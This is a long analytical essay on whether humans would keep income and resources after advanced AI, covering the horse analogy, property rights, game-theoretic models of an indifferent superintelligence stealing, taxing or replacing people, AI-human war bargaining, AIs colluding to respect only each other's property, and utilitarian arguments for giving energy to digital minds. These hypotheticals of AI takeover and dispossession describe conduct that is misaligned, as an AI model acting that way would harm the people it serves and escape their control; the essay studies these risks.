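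The decline came after a long period in which machines made more work for horses. A horse could pull 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, and the demand for transport grew. Railways put long-distance coaches out of business, but they needed horses to take goods and passengers to and from the stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Someone judging from that record in 1900 would have expected the next machine to create more work for horses too. Past automation also created many new jobs for people, but it may be a poor guide to what happens when machines can do nearly everything.

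Most of the displaced horses weren't sent to slaughter. In 1940, American farms lost 314,000 horses and mules, but federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6 percent of that number. Many farmers had grown fond of their old animals and kept them after buying a tractor. In effect, those horses survived because their owners cared slightly about them, rather than because of their work.

Unlike horses, people own things and spend money, often on the work of other people. In *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht uses this difference to argue that demand for human labour would disappear only if no part of anyone's spending went to human work at any stage, from the raw material to the sale. When AI makes one thing cheaper, people spend the savings on something else, and so far much of that money has gone to services such as healthcare and restaurants.

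He imagines an economy in which 85 percent of spending involves no human labour at all. If labour made up at least 30 percent of the cost of everything else, such as elder care and live performance, its share of total spending would be at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

or 4.5 percent. If output grew a thousandfold, that would be 45 times everything the world produces today.

The 15 percent figure is the weak point. Albrecht discusses an objection by Philip Trammell, who expects AI to keep inventing new products that draw spending away from human work. Original Coca-Cola once had half of the American soda market, but its share fell below 20 percent as other drinks appeared, even though many people still liked it. Albrecht replies that some human services would probably survive. That seems right, but the 4.5 percent is no longer a minimum if those services' share of spending keeps shrinking.

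The customers in Albrecht's argument are also human. An indifferent AI in charge of the economy wouldn't pay extra for a human nurse or musician. Like the farmer deciding whether to keep a horse, it would employ people only if their work was worth more to it than the resources they lived on. A paper presented at the Hoover Institution uses the history of horses to argue that neither trade nor competition between superintelligences is likely to protect people from them.

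### Limiting data centres

Smith accepts much of the comparison with horses. Unlike compute, energy and land are needed by both people and AI. If making more compute required only more energy, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food. He gives examples of markets that moved a vital resource away from local people. Agribusiness takes most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In India, growing crops for export probably worsened a famine that killed millions in the late 1800s.

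In his 2026 clarifications, Smith writes that AI's demand for land and energy is a greater economic danger than the loss of jobs. He wants a law limiting data centres so that AI doesn't take too much of the land and energy that people need, though not necessarily the hard cap proposed by the US senator Bernie Sanders. In the original essay he also suggested taxing the owners of AI, and predicted that most governments would step in before people starved.

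A limit on data centres could leave more energy and land for people. It could also keep compute expensive, which would raise the most that people could earn. In Restrepo's model, if a law capped compute at the amount needed to reproduce all human work, workers would receive half of all income instead of almost none.

The effect on pay might not last. If the law limited data centres' electricity use and chips then became 100 times as efficient, the same electricity would provide 100 times as much compute. People would still have their energy, but the price of compute could collapse, and wages with it. To protect wages, the law would have to limit compute itself, and keep doing so as the technology improved.

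Limiting data centres to keep human pay high would mean giving up a great deal. Human doctors would stay well paid because people couldn't use AI doctors that are five times as good. The country might also fall behind one that didn't limit its data centres. A government that wanted people to have enough could instead let the data centres expand, tax the proceeds and pay everyone an income. But people who lived on such payments would depend on the government to continue them.

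Some communities restrict machines and accept the lost output. The Amish, for example, still farm with horses. A commenter on the horse essay joked that, to a horse, the Amish are an aligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals suit those in its care. The horses still have work because the Amish decide which machines to use. Smith's remedy likewise requires people to stay in charge. He assumes humans own the AI and receive its profits, and he worries that AI might one day successfully demand to own the means of production.

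## The view that ownership and bargaining would secure a human share

People wouldn't have to earn compute or energy if they already owned it. Someone who owns a solar farm can charge for its power whether or not she works. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls to almost nothing, and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. If people remained the owners, they could lose every job and still be richer than ever. A small holding would be enough. If humanity owned a billionth of the Sun's output, each person would have about 48 megawatts, more than 5,000 times what the average American uses now.

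An indifferent AI might still let people keep what they own. It may rely on the same property rules itself, and it may lose more by taking people's property than by leaving it alone.

### Capital after AI replaces labour

Rudolf Laine, who published as L Rudolf L, argued in 2024 that capital will matter more once AI can replace labour. By capital he means equipment such as factories and data centres, and the money that pays for it. At present, money often fails to buy talent. The rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX is far ahead. The best people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. AI would remove these obstacles, because once an AI had made a research breakthrough, anyone with enough chips could run copies of that AI.

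People without capital would then have little chance of getting ahead by working. Governments would also have less reason to look after them, since strikes and mutinies are less of a threat to a state that no longer needs workers or soldiers. Laine expects those who own capital when AI arrives to keep their lead permanently.

Laine worries more about power than poverty, and uses a calculation to explain why. Suppose American billionaires gave 1 percent of their wealth to people abroad. He calculates that their wealth would have to double 16 times, growing roughly 70,000-fold, before that 1 percent came to $500,000 for everyone on Earth. His arithmetic is right. Giving 8 billion people $500,000 each would take $4,000 trillion. Dividing that by 70,000 gives $57 billion, which is 1 percent of $5.7 trillion, about what *Forbes* estimated American billionaires were worth in 2024.

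The 1 percent is an assumption about how much billionaires would give, but changing it makes little difference. If they gave a tenth as much, their wealth would need to double just over three more times. The speed of growth matters more. Sixteen doublings take about 375 years at 3 percent a year, but only eight years if wealth doubles every six months.

Land is a bigger problem. Laine measures wealth by what it can buy to meet human needs. If land makes up a tenth of the cost, as in the earlier basket of goods, and its price rises as fast as the billionaires' fortunes, their purchasing power can never rise more than tenfold. Their 1 percent would then never buy more than about $71 worth of goods per person at today's prices. People could partly offset this by using less land, but the calculation works only if growth makes everything people need cheaper.

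People who own capital may also see their share of wealth shrink slowly, even if no one steals from them. Suppose people and AIs earn the same return, but people spend 1 percent of their wealth each year while AIs reinvest everything. People's wealth relative to the AIs' would fall to 37 percent of its starting level after a century, and to about one part in 23,000 after a thousand years. People could still live well, because their wealth would keep growing as long as the return was above 1 percent. But their share of the total would shrink unless they saved at the same rate as the AIs.

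### Why AIs might respect property

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the property argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to sell, so she needs her neighbours to obey the law and respect her property much more than she needs them to share her values.

Matthew Barnett has developed this argument in several online debates. He answered Yudkowsky's example of Arnault and the $77 by pointing out that workers regularly get more than $77 from billionaires by trading their labour. Many countries could conquer a weaker neighbour but trade with it instead, because war would usually leave them worse off than a deal. Barnett expects AIs to grow rich within the existing legal system and so have little to gain by overthrowing it.

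Barnett also thinks each AI would fear setting a precedent. Most people over 80 no longer work, yet younger people don't vote to confiscate their savings, partly because they will be old themselves one day. Newer models will likewise overtake each AI. He doubts that there will be a clear line between humans and AIs, since many AIs will be only as clever as their jobs require. If AIs started taking property from the unproductive, an older AI couldn't be sure of keeping its own.

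In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution and would easily win a war. Guive's main answer is that nobody would trust American property rights afterwards. When the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921, the economy collapsed and Lenin had to retreat from these policies.

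The Bolsheviks, however, took property from people who were running farms and factories, and those people then produced less. If AIs did all the work, taking property from idle human owners would reduce output only if other AIs saw the theft as a threat to themselves, so the argument depends on whether they would.

Yudkowsky and Soares think ownership and bargaining wouldn't secure a human share. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, they point out that nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen. AIs could likewise agree to respect each other's property and ignore everyone else's. They might be able to inspect each other's minds to check for honesty, or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted. People couldn't join such a deal because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a trap. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and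 all the big decisions. They are fairly sure the mice would lose control to the humans there, though they don't claim to know how.

Guive accepts that AIs could instead adopt a rule protecting only AIs, but doubts they would find this easy. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and if several parties built an AI together, one of them could hide a back door in it. There might also be many mixed groups of people and AIs, which would make "AIs against humans" a less natural division. Guive thinks this is much more likely if AI develops gradually. A single AI that far surpassed all others would have no one it needed to reassure. Guive puts the chance of a sudden intelligence explosion driven by software improvements at 5 to 10 percent.

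Historical examples partly support both sides. Guive observes that even the Mongols and the British in India left some property with the people they conquered, but also describes how President Andrew Jackson's government took the Cherokees' land in breach of treaties. This made other tribes less willing to negotiate, yet white Americans went on trusting their own property rights and the economy grew. A legal system can reliably protect one group while letting another be robbed, as happened for centuries in slave-owning societies. Fear of setting a precedent is therefore a reason for AIs to hesitate before taking human property, but a weak one if they can see clearly who is excluded from protection.

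Letting AIs own property might help by giving them something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that under present law, people and AIs each do best by disabling the other first. If AIs could own things and make contracts, both sides could gain more from a long series of small trades. Those gains last only while people have something to sell. Guive's version doesn't require people to sell anything, since AIs might want secure property even when people live entirely on rents.

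### Thompson's four cases

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) uses four cases to examine what would restrain an AI that respected no rules. The AI is indifferent to people, and its goal is to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc that people own.

In the first case, governments can still punish the AI, for instance by limiting its electricity. They will do so only if punishing a theft is better for them than tolerating it. If it is, the AI expects to be punished for stealing, so it buys the zinc. Otherwise it steals the zinc, because the threat isn't credible.

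In the second, no government can punish the AI, but people can move their mines and factories to the territory of a rival superintelligence. Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything in one year, *s* what it gets in each later year after people have left, and *T* what it gets each year if it takes only enough that people stay. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is how much the AI values a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. The AI holds back if

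*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, *δ* must be at least 0.5, so an AI that values next year at least half as much as this year will hold back. This also requires a rival that takes less than the first AI would, because people would gain nothing by moving if every superintelligence took everything.

In the third case, there is one superintelligence and nowhere to go. If it takes everything, people have little reason to produce zinc the next year, so it does better to tax them, on the same condition as before. Thompson is applying the economist Mancur Olson's theory that a ruler with a secure monopoly on theft has an interest in his subjects' output. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. Even if it enslaved people, he argues, it would give them food, healthcare and education where these raised their output.

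In the fourth case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance and wait for delivery. Thompson takes this idea from research on how people in precolonial west central Africa traded with bandits. The AI pays if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much to it as ignoring people. If zinc is worth 4 and ignoring people is worth 3, the AI pays if it values later delivery at three quarters or more of immediate delivery. The payment would also have to be something the AI couldn't take back.

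Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't impose credible sanctions, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He says people do worse in each successive case, but by his own payoffs they do better from a successful trade on credit than from being taxed.

### Whether people would be worth taxing

All four cases assume that the AI wants something people produce and can't get it with fewer resources by replacing them. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage, as Smith does for human jobs. But horses had a comparative advantage too, and farmers still replaced them. Like horses, people use resources that could go to machines instead, including land, energy and zinc deposits that the AI could reassign.

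Suppose the AI can also remove people and run the mines with machines. This costs 10 once, and afterwards the same resources bring in 7 a year, compared with 6 from taxing people. The table shows each policy's total value to the AI, using the earlier numbers for theft and taxation.

| Discount factor | Take everything | Tax people | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.3 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 30 | 25 |
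| 0.95 | 48 | 120 | 130 |

An impatient AI steals, a moderately patient one taxes, and a very patient one replaces people. If machines bring in *R* a year and removing people costs *K*, replacing them beats taxing them when

*R* − *T* > (1 − *δ*)*K*

As *δ* approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches zero, so even a tiny advantage for machines is enough. Patience protects people in Thompson's model only because he leaves out this option. Once it is included, his reason for expecting a superintelligence to be patient becomes a reason to worry, unless people can produce something that machines can't make with the same resources.

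Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests people could pay it to stop, but they would need to have something it wanted.

### What an AI would pay to avoid a fight

An AI that wanted nothing people made might still give them resources to avoid a war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a standard model from political science in which two sides fight over a fixed amount of resources and the war destroys some of those resources. If each side has an even chance of winning and the war would destroy 20 percent, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent, from fighting. Both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 40 percent.

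If the AI has a probability *p* of winning and war destroys a fraction *d*, the most it will leave to people is

1 − *p*(1 − *d*)

If an AI has a 99 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 1 percent of what is at stake, it would concede at most about 2 percent to humans to avoid fighting. If the AI is certain to win, it would concede at most *d*, the share the war would destroy. Goldstein applies this bargaining model only to AIs with roughly human-level power, because a war destroys less as one side becomes overwhelmingly stronger.

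Deals made before then may not last. If both sides know that the AI is getting stronger, people can't trust it to keep today's terms. Goldstein thinks this could lead people to attack while they still have a chance. The AI might foresee the attack and strike first.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, combines the value of human cooperation with the cost of conflict. Suppose that without human help the AI would produce a fraction *θ* of what it produces with it, and that people could destroy a fraction *γ* of its full output. An indifferent AI will leave them less than

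1 − *θ* + *γ*

of all resources. If it could produce 95 percent as much without people, and they could destroy 2 percent, the limit is 7 percent. Once it needs no help, the limit is 2 percent. Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that more capable AIs will need people less and will have less to fear from them.

A small fraction can still be a lot of energy. Suppose people could knock out one terawatt of the AI's power supply. That is 5 percent of the energy the world uses now, but less than three parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output. An AI that would otherwise lose a terawatt forever might give humans up to a terawatt to prevent it. That is more than the 800 gigawatts that human bodies run on, but far less than the AI would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. If it could repair the damage in a year and discounted the future at 5 percent, it would give only about 50 gigawatts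 permanently, enough to run 500 million human bodies. It would give even less as its defences improved.

An AI deciding whether to remove people may also have to consider how other AIs would respond. If those AIs punished any AI that broke property rules, people might keep far more than they could win by their own strength. This part of the bargaining argument holds only if Barnett's argument about precedent is right. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce such rules, and if people have no leverage left, they depend on whether the enforcer chooses to protect them.

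### Competition among AIs

Competition can help people because AIs that want human cooperation will bid against each other until people receive everything their cooperation is worth. In Mohseni's model, that is a share of 1 − *θ*, so people who add 5 percent to an AI's output could get up to 5 percent of its resources. When AIs no longer need people, the highest possible bid is zero, however many AIs there are.

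Competition among people, by contrast, weakens their bargaining power. If an AI can buy what it needs from several similar groups, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. A group that controlled an essential supply, such as the most advanced chips, might keep its bargaining power almost until AIs became fully independent. Everyone else could lose theirs much earlier, and would then depend on how that group treated them.

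Rival AIs may also be unable to share with people without being outgrown by AIs that don't. Suppose some AIs leave 1 percent of their resources to people, others leave nothing, and all of them grow in proportion to what they keep. Mohseni shows that the AIs that leave nothing will spread unless they face an expected penalty of at least 1 percent, such as a 10 percent chance of losing a tenth of their resources. If the AIs that enforce sharing come from the same population, enforcement gets weaker as more of the population leaves nothing.

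How quickly this happens depends on how much the generous AIs give away. If they gave up 4 percent of their resources in each round of growth, about the share of today's energy supply that human bodies would take, AIs that gave nothing would double in size relative to the generous ones in 17 rounds. If they gave up a billionth, it would take nearly 700 million rounds. Competition is therefore most dangerous to people early on, while AIs are still short of energy. Later, even a very small penalty could protect a very small human share.

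Human ownership of the competing AIs might help too. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes companies that people own but AIs run. The companies would hold the compute, and the AIs in charge would have reason to obey the law because fines would use up resources they needed for their own goals. Badly run companies would go out of business. But if the AI managers care more about growth than about the companies' owners, the companies that pay the smallest dividends may grow fastest. The law would then have to protect the owners' income as well as their ownership of the shares.

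In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson worked out what such competition might look like. An em, short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. Anyone with the hardware can copy a skilled em as often as they like. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson expects competition to push wages down to nearly the full cost of the hardware that ems run on. In Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?*, he adds that an em's wage would also cover its share of training costs. If training one em cost $1 million and its owner made a million copies, training would add only a dollar per copy.

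An em earning this little can't afford to give anything away. If it donated 1 percent of its pay, it would have to charge more than its rivals or go without some of the computing it needs to run. Every em could feel sorry for humans and still be unable to help them.

Yet in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson predicts that although people in this world will all soon have to retire, as a group they will be rich and quickly get richer. Their income would come from rent rather than gifts. An em has to pay for the land and hardware it uses, but paying doesn't put it at a disadvantage because its rivals have to pay too. As with Barnett's farmer and labourer, only the owners benefit, and only while somebody enforces their claims against a much larger population that would be better off without them.

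Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". He thinks the em era might last only a year or two before something else replaces it. Ems would typically run at about 1,000 times human speed, so human property rights would have to survive for what felt to the ems like one or two thousand years.

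## The view that a benevolent AI should favour other minds

Even an AI that cared a great deal about welfare might refuse people energy and use it to run digital minds, which exist as software on computers. If those minds can be happy, the same energy might produce far more happiness in them than in people, which would give the AI a moral reason to leave people very little.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* reduces the disagreement to a single number, λ. If λ is 0, the resources that AI agents divert to their own ends are pure waste. If λ is 1, they count as the welfare of humanity's successors, and even a collapse in human consumption is acceptable if the successors gain enough. People who choose different values of λ could therefore expect the same allocation of resources but disagree about whether it would be a disaster.

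### Utility monsters

Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, no matter who has it. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a being that gains so much more from any resource than others lose that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone else to it.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that people might one day build such beings. They prefer the politer term "super-beneficiary" and list nine ways in which a digital mind could get more welfare than a human from the same resources.

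Several of these concern numbers and time. A digital mind needs no food or housing, and it could copy itself as fast as someone could supply the hardware. It might also think thousands of times faster than a person, and so live through thousands of years in one. Copying could also strengthen its claims. If owners kept deleting old minds to make room for newer versions, vast numbers of minds would die young when they could have lived for a very long time. Anyone who thinks an early death is a great loss would have a strong reason to give these minds more computing time.

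Digital minds might also feel better than people can. Boredom and tolerance weaken human pleasures, and designers could leave both out of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating matters nearly as much. Designers could make a digital mind's pleasures as strong as the worst pains, or stronger.

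On other accounts, welfare consists of getting what you want, or of having things like friendship and achievement. A digital mind could have a desire that is very easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers would say that such an odd desire doesn't count, but designers could also build minds that wanted love and knowledge and found both in a virtual world.

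The last of the nine ways is size. The AI would do the most good with huge numbers of tiny minds if welfare grows more slowly than energy use as minds get bigger, and with a few giant minds if it grows faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

Shulman had taken this further in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), which used "hedonium" to mean computing hardware that produces the most pleasure possible per unit of energy. If a civilisation used even a modest share of a galaxy for hedonium, the happiness of all the humans and animals in it would hardly affect the total. He expected that hardware could produce pain just as efficiently, so a benevolent AI would also have to stop others from building hardware for that purpose.

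In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, David Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the possibility that one digital mind would gain more from some energy than a person would with the possibility that many digital minds would gain more in total. The difference matters to anyone who doubts that small benefits to many can together outweigh a great loss to one person. Someone with that doubt could refuse to let a human starve for the sake of a million ordinary digital minds, but would find it harder to refuse a single mind with a million times as much to lose.

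### An example

Suppose a person uses either 100 watts, enough to run a human body, or 2,400 watts, roughly today's average energy use per person. Suppose also that a digital mind uses 20 watts, like a human brain, has experiences as good as a person's, and runs ten times as fast, so it lives through ten years in each calendar year.

The 100 watts could then run five digital minds, which would live a combined 50 years for each year of the person's life. The 2,400 watts could run 120 minds, which would live a combined 1,200 years in that time.

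This assumes that the 20 watts already covers the extra speed. Shulman and Bostrom cite Robin Hanson's estimate that running a mind twice as fast takes nearly twice as much hardware. If 20 watts is the power needed at normal speed, and power rises in proportion, the fast mind needs 200 watts.

| Energy available | Power used by each fast mind | Minds it could run | Years they live through per calendar year |
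|---|---|---|---|
| 100 W | 20 W | 5 | 50 |
| 100 W | 200 W | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2,400 W | 20 W | 120 | 1,200 |
| 2,400 W | 200 W | 12 | 120 |

At 200 watts, running minds faster gains nothing, because the same energy would run ten times as many minds at normal speed. The digital minds still come out ahead in every row, by a factor of 5 to 1,200.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen disputes the last column. He argues that an hour of pain isn't worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts move faster than usual relative to outside events. Many people are inclined to disagree when they imagine a computer replaying a recorded life, once in under an hour and once over decades. The life feels the same from the inside both times, so they think it must contain the same amount of happiness.

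Mogensen replies with the example of a mind that has almost no memory and feels a constant pain, first for one second and then for two. Each moment of the longer pain matches a moment of the shorter one, and the mind could never tell which pain it was having. Yet the longer pain is surely worse.

If Mogensen is right, the number of minds in the table is a better measure than the years they live through. The comparison in the second row would then favour the person over the digital mind by two to one. But a benevolent AI that accepted his argument could run its minds slowly. If power fell in proportion to speed, a mind at a tenth of normal speed would need 2 watts, and 100 watts would give 50 of them a full calendar year of pleasant experience. His argument therefore seems to change which digital minds the AI should run more than whether it should prefer them to people.

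The example also bears on whether such an AI would keep Earth habitable. The sunlight that falls on the planet could instead run nearly 9 million billion minds at 20 watts each, or about a million for every person alive.

### Would digital minds feel anything?

This view depends on whether software can have experiences. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise for *Futures with Digital Minds*, which defines a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median respondent thought there was a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle. Respondents put the chance that someone will eventually create one at 73 percent, and the chance that this will happen by 2030 at 20 percent. Caviola and Saad warn that people who take digital minds seriously were probably more likely to take part.

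The respondents were more sceptical about super-beneficiaries, which the survey defined as digital minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median estimate was that these would account for 7.5 percent of all digital welfare ten years after the first digital mind, and the most common answer was zero. Some doubted that companies would have a commercial reason to build them, and others doubted that welfare keeps rising with computing power. But the example above doesn't depend on super-beneficiaries of that kind, since its digital minds are no happier than people at any moment.

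Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, thinks there could be hundreds of millions of systems that seem to have minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He counts systems by observable traits, such as stable goals and a consistent personality, so the systems he counts may or may not feel anything.

Doubt about whether digital minds are conscious helps humans less than it may seem to. An AI that multiplied each possible benefit by its probability would prefer the 50 years of digital life to one year of human life if it thought there was more than a 2 percent chance that the digital minds were conscious. For 1,200 years of digital life, the threshold would be one in 1,200. Few people who have thought about the subject are that confident that machines can't feel.

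An AI that reasoned this way might fill the solar system with minds that probably felt nothing. If they did feel nothing, and the AI had let everyone die to make room for them, there might be no welfare left. An AI that wanted to avoid that outcome would keep some people alive as insurance, or at least find out more before doing anything irreversible.

According to 80,000 Hours, Mogensen is also researching arguments that a being's freedom and desires could matter even if it experienced nothing. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents doubted that a computer system could have welfare without experience, but they may not have known the literature well.

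### Duties to people who already exist

Many philosophers would object that the minds in the example don't exist yet. Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that morality is about making people happy, not creating happy people. If our duties are only to those who exist, nobody has a duty to create happy digital minds, and it would be wrong to harm people to make room for them. Conklin (2023) argues that we have a duty not to create super-beneficiaries, because they would threaten both humanity's survival and their own.

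Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of this view has strange results. It would mean, for instance, that nobody has a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of people born a century from now. Most people would accept only a weaker version, on which benefits to existing people count for more. But even counting them ten times as much wouldn't outweigh a fiftyfold advantage.

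The objection also no longer applies once digital minds exist, because Narveson's principle gives humans no priority over other existing minds. A superintelligence and its millions of copies might be digital minds, and all of them could benefit from more energy.

People might still have a stronger claim on their own community. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that each agent should weigh others' welfare by how closely they are connected to it. The agent tries to make

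Σ *c* × *w*

as large as possible, where *w* is someone's wellbeing and *c*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the agent's own identity (its memories, relationships and values) that they carry. Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to pay for a computer that feels intense bliss. A utilitarian would have to say yes if the bliss were great enough. Hendrycks says no, because the mayor holds office on behalf of an existing community, and the computer has no part in its life.

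In this theory, beings who carry the same information divide the credit for it. A trillion identical minds together get no more credit than one would, so an AI couldn't justify replacing people just by making more copies of one mind.

The formula gives less protection against intense happiness. Suppose a group of AIs carries 1 percent of a community's identity, perhaps because they learned from its writings, and each is 1,000 times as happy as a person. They would contribute 0.01 × 1,000, or 10, to the community's total. The people, with a wellbeing of 1 each, could contribute at most 0.99. Nozick's monster could therefore still outweigh people if it had even a slight connection to the community. Hendrycks could avoid this by limiting *w*, but people's protection would then depend on the limit rather than on their connections.

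Special duties also depend on who has them. A human mayor of Chicago has duties to the city, but an AI's closest community might be other AIs. Hendrycks wants developers to give each AI a long private history with particular people, so that it comes to regard their welfare as part of its own. Shulman and Bostrom add that people may be closer to the digital assistants they work with every day than to strangers abroad. They also ask whether favouring humans just for being human would resemble racism, if the digital minds had the same abilities and feelings.

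Rights might protect people better. On many moral views, nobody may take what belongs to others just because someone else would gain more from it. For example, giving your neighbour's food to someone hungrier would be theft rather than generosity. Such rights could protect people's homes and farms, and arguably the daylight they depend on. They less clearly entitle people to the sunlight that misses the Earth, which nobody has ever used.

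Ordinary ideas of equality could even work against people. If a government divided today's energy supply equally among 8 billion people and a trillion digital minds, each would get about 20 watts, which is enough for a digital mind but only a fifth of what a human body needs. With equal votes, the digital minds could also outvote people more than a hundred to one.

Shulman and Bostrom think it could be fair to limit the copying of digital minds. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely restrict this, or their welfare systems would go bankrupt. So applying the same rule to digital minds needn't be prejudiced.

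### A share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans get 0.01 percent. By total utilitarian standards, this is about 99.99 percent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think it could also be over 90 percent as good for humans as keeping everything, because even 0.01 percent would make people astronomically rich.

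That second figure depends on how quickly people stop benefiting from more wealth. Going from 0.01 percent of a total to all of it takes about 13 doublings. If each doubling benefited people equally, 8 billion people with 0.01 percent of the Sun's output would gain about 70 percent as much, compared with today, as they would from all of it. If the total were instead the output of the 4 billion galaxies that Vladimir Nesov estimates are within reach, they would gain about 88 percent as much. So the estimate of over 90 percent is plausible if the total is very large or people's needs level off.

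Moral uncertainty is one reason to accept the compromise. An AI that wasn't sure total utilitarianism was true would risk a terrible wrong by leaving people nothing, and could avoid that risk by giving them one part in 10,000 of the resources. But if it weighted each theory's stakes by the probability that the theory was true, the enormous number of digital minds might still favour giving them everything. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that uncertainty justifies reserving at least something for existing people.

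For someone who is certain of total utilitarianism, even this small share is a huge loss. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI turning every galaxy it could reach into hedonium, except the Milky Way, which it would leave to humans and animals. He was inclined to prefer this to hedonium everywhere, and thought someone could have this preference and still give morality great weight.

The mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). He thinks the bliss in other galaxies is irrelevant because the choice affects only the Milky Way. Someone who chose the preserve might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. By utilitarian standards, that would be far worse than every crime in history combined. Dismissing the loss as a small fraction of the total is like excusing a murder because billions of other people are still alive.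 In the earlier example, 0.01 percent of the Sun's output could run about 240 billion digital minds for each person now living.

Häggström's argument shows that a total utilitarian can't treat the preserve as morally trivial, though he says he shares Bostrom's preference for it. Others, like Nozick, would take the conclusion as evidence against total utilitarianism. They can accept that digital minds would be happier and more numerous than people and still deny that we should do whatever produces the most total happiness.

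Even a total utilitarian might have a practical reason to agree to the compromise. Claiming the last 0.01 percent wouldn't be worth it if doing so added more than a one in 10,000 chance of losing everything, for example in a war. But this reason would no longer apply once the AI was strong enough to take everything safely.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemic against utilitarians at AI companies, calls the share left to humans a "terrarium". It warns that people who think this way would probably choose AIs over humans if they couldn't have both. It cites a single estimate, by the researcher Andrew Critch, that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally superior. The essay also lists personal ties between AI companies and the effective altruism movement, but these are weak evidence of what anyone would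 do if faced with that choice.

The compromise would also have to last after digital minds vastly outnumbered people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to keep the compromise. They compare this with societies that willingly support the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. Designing minds to agree to an arrangement that favours their makers may seem manipulative, like editing a child's genes to make the child obedient. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a child has inclinations of its own without editing, whereas whoever builds a digital mind has to give it some preferences.

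## Whether scarcity would persist

An AI with energy to spare wouldn't have to choose between serving people and running digital minds or its own projects. What people would receive therefore depends partly on whether compute and energy would still be scarce. A resource is scarce if, at a price of zero, people and AIs would want more of it than exists. Air isn't scarce by this definition, because everyone can breathe as much as they like even though the atmosphere is finite.

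### Price times quantity

Making something cheaper doesn't by itself free any resources. Total spending is the price of each unit times the number of units:

*S* = *p* × *q*

Spending rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If the price falls to a tenth, spending halves if buyers take five times as many units and rises fivefold if they take fifty times as many.

The same rule applies to energy, with energy per calculation in place of price. If chips become ten times as efficient and people run fifty times as many calculations, the chips draw five times as much power. Some price cuts save no energy, for instance when a seller accepts a smaller profit.

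Economists measure this response as an elasticity, *n*, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If *n* is constant, use is proportional to *p*⁻ⁿ and spending to *p*¹⁻ⁿ, so a fall in price raises spending only if *n* is above 1. A tenfold fall multiplies spending by 3.2 if *n* is 1.5 and cuts it to about a third if *n* is 0.5. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons described a case in which *n* was above 1. Better steam engines burned less coal for each job, but Britain burned more coal overall because engines became profitable for many more jobs.

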